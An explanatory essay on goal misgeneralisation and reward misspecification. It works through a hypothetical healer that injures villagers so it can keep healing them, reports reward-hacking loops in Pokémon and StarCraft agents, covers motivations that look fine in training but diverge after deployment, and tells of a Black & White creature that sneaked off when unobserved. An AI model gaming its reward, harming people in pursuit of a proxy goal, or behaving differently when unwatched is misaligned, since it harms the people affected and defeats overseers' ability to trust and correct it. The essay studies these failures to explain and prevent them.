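# Goal misgeneralisation in learned agents: why a creature trained to heal might harm people to keep healing them

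## Rewards, goals and the ways they come apart

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. In a thought experiment not based on any documented incident, designers want a creature to look after the people in a simulated village. In training it earns points for healing the injured, and it becomes good at finding and treating them. Later, in a village where nobody is hurt, it knocks people down and then heals them. Whether this counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on exactly what earned the points, which the example does not specify.

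### Reinforcement learning in outline

Designers would train such a creature by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The system, called an agent, observes its situation at each step and chooses an action. It chooses according to a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A reward function assigns a number to each step. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as R: S × A × S → ℝ, meaning that it takes the state before an action, the action, and the state afterwards, and returns a real number. If the creature bandages a bleeding villager and the villager recovers, that step might score 1, while a walk across the square might score 0.

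What training pushes up is the return, the sum of these rewards over time:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the return; with γ = 0.99, it adds about 0.90. The discount factor therefore determines how much effort a later reward can justify now, which matters for a healer that has to injure people before it can be rewarded for healing them.

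Training usually starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The agent acts, and the learning algorithm compares the return with what it had predicted, then adjusts the weights so that actions with better results than predicted become more probable in similar situations. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. The situations that the agent meets during training make up the training distribution, and anything else is "out of distribution". Rewards never corrected the policy in those other situations, so its behaviour there depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned in training.

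### The wish, the reward and the learned goal

What the designers want, what the reward function rewards, and what the trained agent pursues are easily confused. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them using labels from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. The "wishes" are the objective the designers have in mind, which may not be written down. The "blueprint" is the objective they use to build the system. The "behaviour" is the objective that best describes what the system does. For the healer, the wish might be a village of healthy people, and the blueprint might be one point per completed treatment. The behaviour is whatever objective an observer would infer after watching the creature for a week.

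A reward can differ from what people actually want. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, food and daughter included. The healer's reward goes wrong in a more specific way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, explains that reward functions often mix what people value for itself with what they value as a means to something else. Healing is a means to health, and people want healing only because injuries happen. A reward for healing therefore makes sense only if injuries come from elsewhere, not if the agent can cause them. The same gap can arise with language models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may optimise a model to predict the next word of a text when they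 want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers.

The usual description of reinforcement learning makes it easy to miss the gap between the reward function and the agent's behaviour. A standard textbook defines the field as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", which can suggest that a trained agent wants reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this inference is mistaken, at least for methods that adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it earned. In those methods, reward determines how much to strengthen whatever the agent has just done. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen the parts of the network that spot rubbish and carry it. The robot might later work out that the button exists, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to press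 it.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then policies that seek reward, the object or red things all score the same. Evolution is the standard precedent, since it selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care about food and love. In the healer's training village, "earn points", "treat injuries" and "make people well" may call for identical actions, in which case agents with any of these goals would get the same score.

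Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but this does not show that a trained agent has reward as its goal. Even a policy with the highest possible return need not represent reward. It only has to act as if it did in the situations where someone has checked. Turner also replies, and this seems right, that the theorems' conditions fail in practice, because a real agent does not try every action in every situation, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

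An agent could still pursue reward. Turner thought reward was unlikely to become an agent's main aim, but Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat it as one of several plausible aims. In their model, a pattern of computation inside an AI system gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A pattern that seeks reward can gain influence this way. So can a pattern with a long-term aim, if it performs well in training in order to reach deployment with its influence intact, and so can a collection of narrow motives that together produce a high score. Mallen, in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that these motivations can produce the same behaviour in training and radically different behaviour afterwards.

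Language models complicate Turner's argument, and the essay sets them aside as a case it had not analysed. They are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen an idea they already have. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has come to care about its score. OpenAI has tested this by teaching a model that its grader rewards one style of code while its user or developer prefers another. Turner's argument still supports a more modest point, that the reward function does not by definition state the agent's goal.

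### Three failures and how to tell them apart

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) briefly defines the main ways training can go wrong. In a capability failure, which the paper calls "capability misgeneralization", the policy acts incompetently out of distribution. For example, a healer trained on flat ground falls into a ditch in a hilly village and treats nobody.

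Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the rewards and what the designers prefer, and reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that exploits it. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that human judges were supposed to reward for grabbing a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp, and the judges rewarded it. A misspecified reward function for the healer would give one point per treatment regardless of who caused the injury, so the creature would raise its score by wounding people and then healing them.

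In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal. Suppose the function rewards a healer for every villager in good health and heavily penalises it for every wound it inflicts, but the healer has no means of wounding anyone during training. A drive to perform treatments then leads it to do what the designers want. If the healer later gets a club, the same drive leads it to injure people so that it can treat them, even though the reward function would give it a lower score for doing so.

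The most practical way to distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralisation is to score the bad behaviour with the original reward function. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent exploiting a misspecified reward scores highly while it misbehaves, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly.

Shah and colleagues show a capability failure and a goal failure in the same agent. The agent moved through a simulated three-dimensional landscape, earning reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, a capability failure resulted: it got stuck near the edge of the map and acted incoherently. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the result was a goal failure.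 It followed expertly and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. Getting stuck or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The goal failure was therefore worse than the capability failure, which is the main reason for giving it a separate name.

Goal misgeneralisation can be hard to tell from misspecification. Suppose the healer is paid one point per treatment and, as before, cannot wound anyone in training. Every point it earns there is deserved, and an inspector would find nothing wrong. Once it gets the club, it wounds people and heals them, and its score rises. From the outside, this looks just like the case in which the reward was right. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, noting that a designer can write a proxy that works throughout training and fails only beyond it. But this case is misspecification by the test of the score,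 because the function was wrong from the start and training never included the situations that would have revealed the error.

People often use "goal misgeneralisation" loosely to include failures that start with a bad reward, particularly a badly chosen shaping reward, which is an extra reward for an intermediate step, meant to speed up learning. The healer is usually an example of this loose sense. From here on, we use the term only when the reward was correct. If a failure starts with a bad reward, we call it misspecification, however odd the resulting drive.

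Outsiders cannot always tell whether a harmful behaviour comes from goal misgeneralisation or from a faulty reward. InstructGPT, an early assistant built on the language model GPT-3, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store, although its developers had fine-tuned it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the fine-tuning contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the training data as well as the intended goal did, which would make this a case of goal misgeneralisation. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was faulty. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had been inconsistent on such questions. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, and it would be hard to settle without the ratings.

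The classification also affects the remedy. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates how rewarding those results will be. Better predictions would ordinarily make the agent more reliable in new situations. But if its reward estimates are skewed, better predictions can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a healer that valued treating injuries over people's health would be better at causing falls and fractures if it understood them better.

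### Two published definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as goal-directed behaviour with low reward out of distribution. To make "goal-directed" precise they take a trajectory τ, the full sequence of what a policy did, and compare two explanations of it. Under one, the policy is an agent pursuing some reward function R; under the other it is a "device", a fixed rule with no aim. Each explanation gets a probability:

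A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

D(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the weight given to each reward function or device before observing the behaviour. A common choice is to make P(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that a trajectory becomes exponentially more probable as its reward under R increases. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and A(τ) exceeds D(τ) on average. The same quantities can then be used to identify which goal best explains the behaviour.

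Langosco and colleagues tested this method in a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal. The method assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. It assigned 0.0674 to a policy that had memorised one path and got lost when its starting point changed. The method therefore distinguished the two correctly in this small world, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in large environments the calculation becomes intractable and a sensible choice of η is hard to find.

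Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. It occurs when a model's behaviour in a new setting is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They add the condition that the model must have the capabilities the intended goal requires in that setting. A model is capable of a task if it needs only a little further tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without further tuning.

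The added condition matters when a healer that can treat only cuts and broken bones arrives in a village with a plague. It goes from house to house applying bandages, and the villagers die anyway. Its behaviour is purposeful and its reward is low, so its goal has misgeneralised under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this is a capability failure, because brief tuning would not give the healer a cure. The healer with the club qualifies as a case of goal misgeneralisation under both definitions. It is able to leave people alone, and a short period of training in which it lost points for wounds would probably show this.

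The stricter version is more useful for diagnosis because it identifies failures caused by the goal rather than a missing skill. But it sets no threshold for "a little further tuning", and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. Almost any behaviour is also consistent with some goal if the observer can invent the goal afterwards. Langosco and colleagues use the weights η to guard against this. Shah and colleagues do so by choosing only examples in which the model does almost as well as possible at some non-trivial task.

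Neither definition depends on how the system works internally. Shah and colleagues state that a model need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter notion, the "internally-represented goal", which a policy has only if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. A healer could meet both of the earlier definitions without making such predictions. It might have one habit of striking whoever stands nearby and another of bandaging whoever bleeds, without predicting that striking people will give it someone to bandage.

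## The healer worked through with numbers

An example with one patient shows how a reward for healing can also reward hitting people. The patient has ten health points when well and arrives with seven. At each step the healer can choose "heal", which restores one point, up to the maximum of ten; "strike", which removes one; or "wait", which changes nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

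### Rewarding each point restored

Suppose the healer earns 1 for every point it restores. If it heals three times and then waits for ever, its return is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

By then the patient is well, and there is nothing left to earn unless the healer causes a new injury. A strike at the fourth step earns nothing, but it makes possible a heal at the fifth, which adds 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the healer keeps alternating, it earns another reward every second step, each worth 0.81 times the one before. Together these later rewards come to

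0.9⁴ / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 3.45

The return rises to about 6.16, and no other plan earns more. Over half of it comes from treating injuries that the healer caused. The healer still treats the original injuries first, as fast as it can, because injuring people earlier would only delay rewards that are already available. Its behaviour therefore looks excellent to anyone who watches only the first three steps.

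Similar, older examples involve cleaning. Russell and Norvig (1995) warn in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook, against measuring a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up, since a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition, a vacuum cleaner dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and may create work for itself.

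*Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview about Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, includes his story of a child who did the same thing. The young daughter of his collaborator Tom Griffiths swept some rubbish off the floor with a toy brush and pan and put it in the bin, and her father praised her sweeping. She promptly tipped the rubbish back onto the floor so that she could sweep it up and be praised again.

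### The same loop in two video games

Something very close to the healer's loop has happened by accident. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play a 1996 game in which the player travels with a team of fighting creatures. To encourage the agents to keep the team healthy, they added a reward for health regained but subtracted nothing for health lost. Restoring one creature from empty to full earned 2.5, more than the 2 for completing a step in the story. The discount factor was 0.997, so a reward thirty time steps away kept over 90% of its value.

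Agents that started with a creature called Bulbasaur learned to seek out wild bats in a cave. Bulbasaur has a move that drains health from its opponent, and the bats have one that drains it back, so the fights went on almost endlessly, with steady healing. When Bulbasaur was close to fainting, the agent took it to the game's equivalent of a hospital and earned another reward there. These agents healed about 399 times per playthrough, compared with 13 for the standard agent, which started with a different creature, and 23 for skilled human players. They reached the cave in 94% of playthroughs but never reached the city beyond it. Without the healing reward, agents starting with Bulbasaur reached the city in 26% of playthroughs.

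In several other versions of the experiment, at least one training run in five produced an agent that repeatedly fought wild creatures near its home town and went back to the player's mother to be healed.

Removing the reward also caused problems, because it had been teaching useful behaviour as well as perverse behaviour. The standard agent seldom exploited the reward, and without it that agent's hospital visits fell from about 19 per playthrough to 0.04. It beat the game's second major opponent in 7% of playthroughs instead of 27%, although results varied a great deal between runs.

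*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes the reverse case. In battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One faction's shields grow back, so instead of finishing these units off, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. Like the healer, these agents needed their victims to survive so that they could keep earning reward. If patients in the ward died at zero health, a healer that earned points by healing would be careful never to take a patient's last point of health.

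### How large a penalty stops the loop

The obvious fix is to penalise the agent for causing damage. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Agents* (2022) raise the question of whether to add a large penalty when the vacuum cleaner dumps dirt. In the ward example, we can calculate how large the penalty must be.

Let each lost health point cost the healer p. A strike costs p now and makes possible a reward of 1 one step later, which is worth γ now. One round of striking and healing is therefore worth

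γ − p

and the loop pays whenever p is less than γ, here 0.9. With a penalty of 0.5, each round still gains 0.4 and the healer goes on hitting the patient. At exactly 0.9 it has nothing to gain or lose by the loop, and above that every round loses. Longer loops are easier to deter: if the healer strikes k times and then heals k times, it profits only when p is less than γ to the power k. A penalty of at least γ therefore rules out all of them.

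As γ approaches 1, the penalty has to approach the full value of the reward. Setting p to 1 works for every γ below 1, and the reward then equals the change in the patient's health, up or down. Christian likewise says in the interview that a designer who gives points for progress must take away as many for going backwards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) warns more generally that extra rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they have a "potential-based" form, built from a score for each state.

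The calculation assumes that the sensors record every lost point. If they record only a fraction q, the average penalty per lost point is q × p, which must reach γ to remove the net gain from the loop. With p at 1, the loop produces a net gain again once the sensors miss more than one lost point in ten.

What the designers penalise also matters. A penalty for each strike covers only the method of injury they thought of, and the healer could still injure people by leaving a floor wet. The Pokémon agents never attacked their own team but looked for bats that would, so a penalty for attacking team members would have changed nothing. A penalty for lost health would have applied to the loop, but it might also have discouraged fights that the game requires, so it would have needed testing.

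### Rewarding health itself

The alternative is to reward the patient's condition instead of events. After each action, the healer receives −1 for every health point still missing. If it heals three times and then waits, the patient is missing two points after the first step, one after the second and none after that, so the return is −2 − 0.9 = −2.90. Every later round of striking and healing leaves the patient a point short for one step, which lowers the return. The table compares three plans under four rewards, with γ at 0.9.

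| Reward | Heal, then wait | Heal, then alternate strike and heal | Only wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per point restored | 2.71 | 6.16 | 0 |
| The same, −0.5 per point lost | 2.71 | 4.24 | 0 |
| The same, −1 per point lost | 2.71 | 2.33 | 0 |
| −1 per missing point per step | −2.90 | −6.74 | −30 |

Under the last reward, striking is never the best choice, whatever the discount factor. Replacing a strike with a wait in any plan leaves the patient healthier at that step and at least as healthy at every later one, because the remaining actions are the same and start from better health. The agent can't make up for the strike by healing the patient later, because this reward gives nothing for the act of healing.

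*Intelligent Agents* recommends the same change for the vacuum cleaner, giving it one point for each clean square at each time step. Its general rule is to measure what one wants to happen in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. By that rule, Griffiths should have praised the clean floor.

Designers often reward events anyway, because the state they want may be too rare for an agent to learn from. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game. Agents reach its final goal so rarely that they learn nothing if that is all they are rewarded for. Designers commonly reward the game's score instead, which includes points for things like killing monsters. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made little attempt to go further. Rewarding the desired state is easier on the ward, because a patient's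 health gives feedback at every step.

A reward based on states can still favour the wrong state. Krakovna and colleagues recount an experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

Suppose that a patient's three missing points can never be restored, and that patients who die drop out of the count. If the healer waits forever, its total penalty is 30. If it strikes the patient seven times, until the patient dies, the total is about 29.03, so the healer would kill. The argument that striking never reduces the penalty depends on worse health always scoring worse, which is no longer true when the dead are left out of the count. Counting a dead patient as permanently missing all ten points makes it true again.

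Doctors' pay raises the same choice. A doctor who charges per treatment earns more from sick patients than from well ones and has no financial reason to prevent illness. Few would injure anyone for the fee, since they care about other things too and could be prosecuted, but the fee can tempt them to give unnecessary treatment. A doctor who is paid a monthly fee only while a patient is well earns more by preventing illness and curing it quickly.

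But someone has to measure health. If the doctor's own diagnosis is the measure, the easiest course is to declare everybody well, and if survival is the measure, years in a coma count as success. *Intelligent Agents* warns of the first problem in general terms, noting that an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could do perfectly by deluding itself. The symmetrical penalty that works in the ward is also hard to apply to people because, as Christian points out, an employer can't simply take back someone's salary after a mistake.

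### A correct reward and a one-sided ward

In the next case, the reward is again for health, counted correctly, and only the training changes. Each training shift starts with twenty people, each missing three points, and ends after fifty steps. There are sixty points to restore and time for only fifty heals, so someone always needs treatment. The healer does best by treating an injured person at every step.

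At least three different goals would lead it to do exactly that:

- **People are healthy.** The healer wants everyone at full health, and treating the injured is how it gets them there.
- **Perform healing.** The healer wants acts of healing to happen, as many and as soon as possible.
- **Raise low health.** The healer responds to an injury by treating it and is otherwise indifferent.

A healer that wants to perform healing has no reason to strike during training, even if it is free to and knows what a strike does. It can heal at most once per step, and there is always somebody to heal, so a strike would waste a step. All three healers therefore get the same score.

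Then the healer moves to a ward where everyone is well. A healer that wants people to be healthy waits, and it might fix a loose stair before anyone falls. A healer that responds only to injuries also waits, but it leaves the stair alone and treats whoever falls. The two would look equally harmless until the first accident.

A healer that can plan, and whose goal is to perform healing, starts hitting people so that it can heal them. By that goal, alternating strikes and heals scores 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, while waiting scores 0. Under the reward it was trained on, the same behaviour scores about −5.26 and waiting still scores 0, so this is goal misgeneralisation. The healer that scored 6.16 in the first calculation was instead exploiting a misspecified reward.

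This can happen even if the ward isn't entirely free of injuries. Suppose another building has so many injured people that the healer could heal at every step once it got there, which would be worth 10 on arrival. If the walk takes seven steps, the discounted value is about 4.78 and the healer goes. If the walk takes eight steps, the healer has the same goal, but the value falls to about 4.30, so it stays and strikes the nearest person.

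### What kind of agent would strike

The calculations show which actions score best under different goals. Whether a trained system would take those actions depends on how it chooses what to do, and this differs between the flawed reward and the correct one.

When the reward is for points restored, the healer can learn to strike and then heal without any foresight. It only has to try the sequence, which a policy choosing at random among the three actions will do about once in every nine pairs of steps. Training can then strengthen the sequence because it led to reward. The Pokémon agents found their loops by similar trial and error, without searching ahead. Longer loops are harder to find by chance, and Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses, so a bad reward can look safe when the learner is weak.

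Under the correct reward, every strike lowers the healer's score, so strikes become rarer early in training, when it still acts at random. Suppose it ends up with a reactive policy, one that responds to what it observes without predicting consequences. The simple vacuum cleaner in *Intelligent Agents* works this way. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. A reactive healer in a ward full of well people has seen nothing similar before, and its training never rewarded it for hitting anyone. It would more likely stand idle or bandage well people than strike them.

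Animals sometimes do the equivalent. *Intelligent Agents* describes a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle carries on and makes the movements of plugging the nest without it.

A language model studied by Shah and colleagues also gave useless help. They showed it ten example conversations in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It did not make the sum harder so that it could ask more questions, which would have been the equivalent of the healer striking people to keep healing them.

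Only a more capable healer would strike people after training on a correct reward. It has to know that a strike lowers health, look at least two steps ahead, and rank possible futures by how much healing they contain instead of by how healthy people are. It may learn what a strike does from the same early accidents that made a reactive policy avoid strikes. Whether it would rank futures by healing is uncertain, because the training fits both rankings and we can't tell from the numbers in the ward which one a planner would learn. In experiments, some simpler agents kept collecting things that had only been useful as a means to something else, though none had to injure anyone to do it.

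The healer might also keep learning after it arrives in the new ward. If someone still measures everyone's health and feeds the correct reward back into training, the healer will start to lose points for striking and should strike less often. But the correction comes only after the harm, sometimes long after. Pleines and colleagues collected 65,536 steps of play, spread over 32 copies of the game, before each round of updates. On that schedule, a healer that alternated strikes and heals would strike 32,768 times before its first correction. Shah and colleagues saw a similar delay in a simulated woodcutter, which learned restraint only after it had cut down nearly all its trees.

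Christian observes that researchers often overlook this period because they discard everything an agent did before it became an expert. He compares agents that are still learning to children, who share the world with everyone else and can hurt people while they learn. In the ward, the next heal repairs each strike. If a strike could kill, the healer would learn not to strike only after a patient had died.

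## How the creature in Black &amp; White learned what to want

Black & White, a 2001 video game by Lionhead Studios, let players raise a creature that learned, like the healer, from reward and punishment. The player is a god on an island of villagers and needs their worship, out of love or fear, to cast spells called miracles. The creature is an animal the player chooses, such as an ape, a cow or a tiger, and it grows up during the game and acts on its own. According to GamesRadar+'s *Playing God*, the designer Peter Molyneux began work on the game in February 1998 with a team of nine. Richard Evans, who led AI at Lionhead, was responsible for the creature's mind. He had studied philosophy and then artificial intelligence, according to Game Developer's *Richard Evans*.

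The creature learns from the player, who can stroke or slap it, gently or hard, after it acts. It also learns from its own experience. Wexler (2002), in *Artificial Intelligence in Games*, describes a creature that knows from birth that eating relieves hunger but not what to eat. It bites a fence, which tastes horrible and barely relieves its hunger, and it becomes less inclined to eat fences.

The creature can learn miracles too, including healing. According to the Black and White Wiki, the healing miracle restores a villager to full health and helps give the god a good reputation. Wischik reports in *Black&White creature training, or, Watch what he's thinking!* that a creature can also heal without magic, by picking a villager up, petting it and putting it down. The guide was compiled from players' reports, and Wischik thanks Evans among its contributors. Creatures also threw villagers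 about for fun, so the game contained everything a creature would need to keep hurting villagers and healing them.

### From a desire to an action

Evans used a different technique for each part of the creature's mind. Ontañón (2012), in *Machine Learning in Games*, describes how the parts fit together. The bottom layer consists of beliefs, which are lists of objects' properties. In one list that Wexler reproduces, a fence obstructs walking with strength 1.0, a shallow river with 0.5 and a rock with 0.1.

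Above these is a small, fixed set of desires, such as hunger and anger. A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, sets the strength of each one. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

strength = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Suppose hunger has two inputs, lack of energy (0.6) and the sight of food (0.5), with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Its strength is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.68. If the player strokes the creature for eating whenever it sees food, the weight on the sight of food might rise to 0.8, and hunger would reach 0.88 in the same situation. The programmers decided which inputs each desire had, and learning changed only the weights.

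For each desire, the creature also learned a decision tree, a series of questions used to decide whether an object suits that desire. The creature then formed an intention by pairing a desire with an object, as in "destroy town". Next it formed a more specific plan that included the means, such as throwing a stone, and the game turned this plan into a list of movements.

Learning could therefore change how strongly a creature wanted something and what it directed the desire at, but it could not give the creature a new desire. The creature also had no general ability to plan, which Wexler calls a drastic omission. He explains that it looked up the response to its current desire in a table and did not work out sequences of actions. So a creature that loved healing, like the reactive healer, could not have planned to injure people so that it could heal them.

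Even so, a desire could become harmful by growing too strong. Wischik warns that if an owner praises a creature heavily for kindness but too little for eating and sleeping, it may neglect itself until it collapses. One player left a good-natured gorilla alone for nine hours. It repeatedly collected fish from the lake for the villagers, died on the way to their food store and came back to life in its pen. It died in the same spot each time, and a pile of food grew by the lake.

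### The creature that tried to eat itself

The best-known story about the creature's mind involves no learning. In Molyneux's account, published by Eurogamer, a creature began clawing at its own leg because its code sent it after the nearest nutritious thing, which was its own body.

A programmer wrote the rule behind this behaviour. The creature did not learn it from being stroked or slapped, although it looks like a drive gone wrong. The rule left out an exception that anyone would take for granted. Molyneux told GameStar (1998) about a similar mistake with computer-controlled imps that worked too slowly. He changed a line so that the computer would slap them when they dawdled, but forgot to add that it should not beat them to death.

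A programmer can fix faults like these by finding the relevant line of code and adding an exception, but a learned habit of eating the wrong thing isn't stored in any one line. The creature's owner has to guess which experiences taught it the habit, then provide others to outweigh them.

### Nine attacks on towns

Evans published an example of how a decision tree grows from a player's feedback, and Wexler reproduces it. A creature has attacked nine towns. After each attack the player stroked it (a positive number) or slapped it (a negative number), except once, when the response was neutral. The last column of the table, which is not in Evans's example, gives a variation, explained below, in which some of the towns belong to other tribes.

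| Town attacked | Feedback | Tribe | Tribe in the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, weak defence | −1.0 | Celtic | Norse |
| Enemy, weak defence | +0.4 | Celtic | Celtic |
| Friendly, strong defence | −1.0 | Norse | Norse |
| Enemy, strong defence | −0.2 | Norse | Celtic |
| Friendly, medium defence | −1.0 | Greek | Norse |
| Enemy, medium defence | +0.2 | Greek | Greek |
| Enemy, strong defence | −0.4 | Greek | Greek |
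| Enemy, medium defence | 0.0 | Aztec | Aztec |
| Friendly, weak defence | −1.0 | Aztec | Norse |

To build the tree, the program tries splitting the attacks by each feature and keeps the split that best groups similar feedback together. It then repeats the process within each group. Evans based this on Ross Quinlan's ID3 algorithm.

We can measure how mixed graded feedback is by squaring each number's distance from its group's average and adding the results. The total for all nine attacks is 2.62. Splitting them by tribe lowers it only to 2.52, and splitting by defence to 2.48, but splitting by friend or enemy lowers it to 0.40. The tree therefore splits first on whether the town is friendly. If it is, the tree's output is not to attack, since all four attacks on friendly towns earned −1.0.

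For the five enemy towns, defence is a better second question than tribe because it leaves less unexplained variation (0.04 rather than 0.18). The creature should attack weak towns and avoid strong ones. The two medium towns earned +0.2 and 0.0, and the tree that Wexler reproduces separates them by tribe, so the creature should attack the Greek town but not the Aztec one.

Storey gives almost the same table in *Decision Trees*, but his tree stops splitting one step earlier. It predicts the average feedback for each level of defence, which is 0.4 for weak enemy towns, 0.1 for medium ones and −0.3 for strong ones, and doesn't split by tribe. An Aztec enemy town with medium defence is therefore a mildly good target in Storey's tree but not a target in Wexler's. The player had given no feedback on such towns, so the creature's attitude to them depends on where the program stops splitting.

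The measure of disorder matters as well. ID3 normally uses entropy, which Storey defines as

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of examples in category i. Entropy counts categories and ignores how far apart the numbers are. If we sort the nine responses into just two categories, approval and everything else, the entropy starts at 0.764. Splitting by friend or enemy lowers it to 0.539, but splitting by tribe lowers it to 0.528, so tribe narrowly becomes the first question. The resulting tree gives the right verdict on all nine towns, as Wexler's does. But it would spare every Norse and Aztec town, including weakly defended enemies that Wexler's tree marks for attack.

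### The same feedback, another lesson

Now suppose the player feels the same as before, but the friendly towns in this part of the island all happen to be Norse and the enemy towns all belong to other tribes. The last column of the table shows this case, in which four towns have changed tribe but the player gives the same strokes and slaps.

Splitting by friend or enemy still leaves 0.40 on the squared-distance measure, but splitting by tribe now leaves 0.36. The tree therefore splits by tribe first, and the creature learns never to attack the Norse. It has met only enemies among the other tribes, so the tree never checks whether a town is friendly.

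When the creature later comes to a friendly Celtic town with weak defences, the tree predicts feedback of +0.4, and the creature attacks its owner's allies. It leaves a Norse enemy alone. None of the player's nine responses was a mistake, and the creature is still as good at destroying towns, so this is goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense.

A single hard slap after that attack would correct the tree. The slap adds a tenth row of −1.0 for a friendly Celtic town. Splitting by tribe then leaves 1.17, while splitting by friend or enemy still leaves 0.40, so the tree again splits by friend or enemy first. Because the creature learns from so few examples, it can be misled and corrected quickly, but as in the ward, the correction comes only after the harm.

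The trees have another limitation, which better examples would not remove. *Postcard from GDC 2005* (Sánchez-Crespo Dalmau, 2005) explains that they learned to predict the player's reaction. That reaction depends on what the player sees. Wischik relays a report of an ape that liked pork and had learned that its owner disapproved. It waited until the owner was distracted, then sneaked off to eat. Wischik attributes such deceit to excessive punishment.

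### What the stroke was for

In the published example, each response clearly concerns an attack on a town, but in play the creature had to work out what a stroke or slap was about. Wischik explains that if a player slaps it for eating a fish, it learns to ignore hunger, to eat fish less, to stay away from the shore, and that its god is not nice. The game then displays only the strongest of these lessons, that the creature will eat less when hungry.

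Players who wanted to teach a creature what to eat often handed it good food and stroked it for eating, but it learned to eat whatever they handed it. Wischik recommends letting the creature pick up food for itself before rewarding it, and more generally varying the circumstances. If the player punishes it for eating fish both when it is hungry and when it is full, and praises it for eating other things when hungry, the lessons about hunger cancel out and the creature learns to avoid fish.

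One of Wischik's warnings closely resembles the healer's loop. A player had trained a creature to catch fireballs and throw them back at the enemy. Creatures learning this trick miss some catches and things burn, so it helps if they already know the water miracle, which puts fires out. But the owner has to make sure the creature understands that the praise is for putting out the fire, not for missing the catch. A creature that drew the wrong conclusion would let fireballs land, without having planned to start a fire.

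### Guessing why the player did it

The creature also learned by watching the player, and a special leash strengthened this effect. Because the creature acted from desires, it had to guess why the player had done something rather than just copy the player's movements. If it liked the player, it then tried to do the same. Wexler adds that it kept a model of the player's personality, which it used to judge what would please them.

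The guess could easily be wrong. Wischik gives the example of a player who throws rocks into the sea to teach throwing. The creature picks up a rock, walks to the shore and carefully places the rock in the water, copying the result instead of the throw. Likewise, a creature that practises fireballs on rocks learns to attack rocks, so Wischik advises players to demonstrate on the real target.

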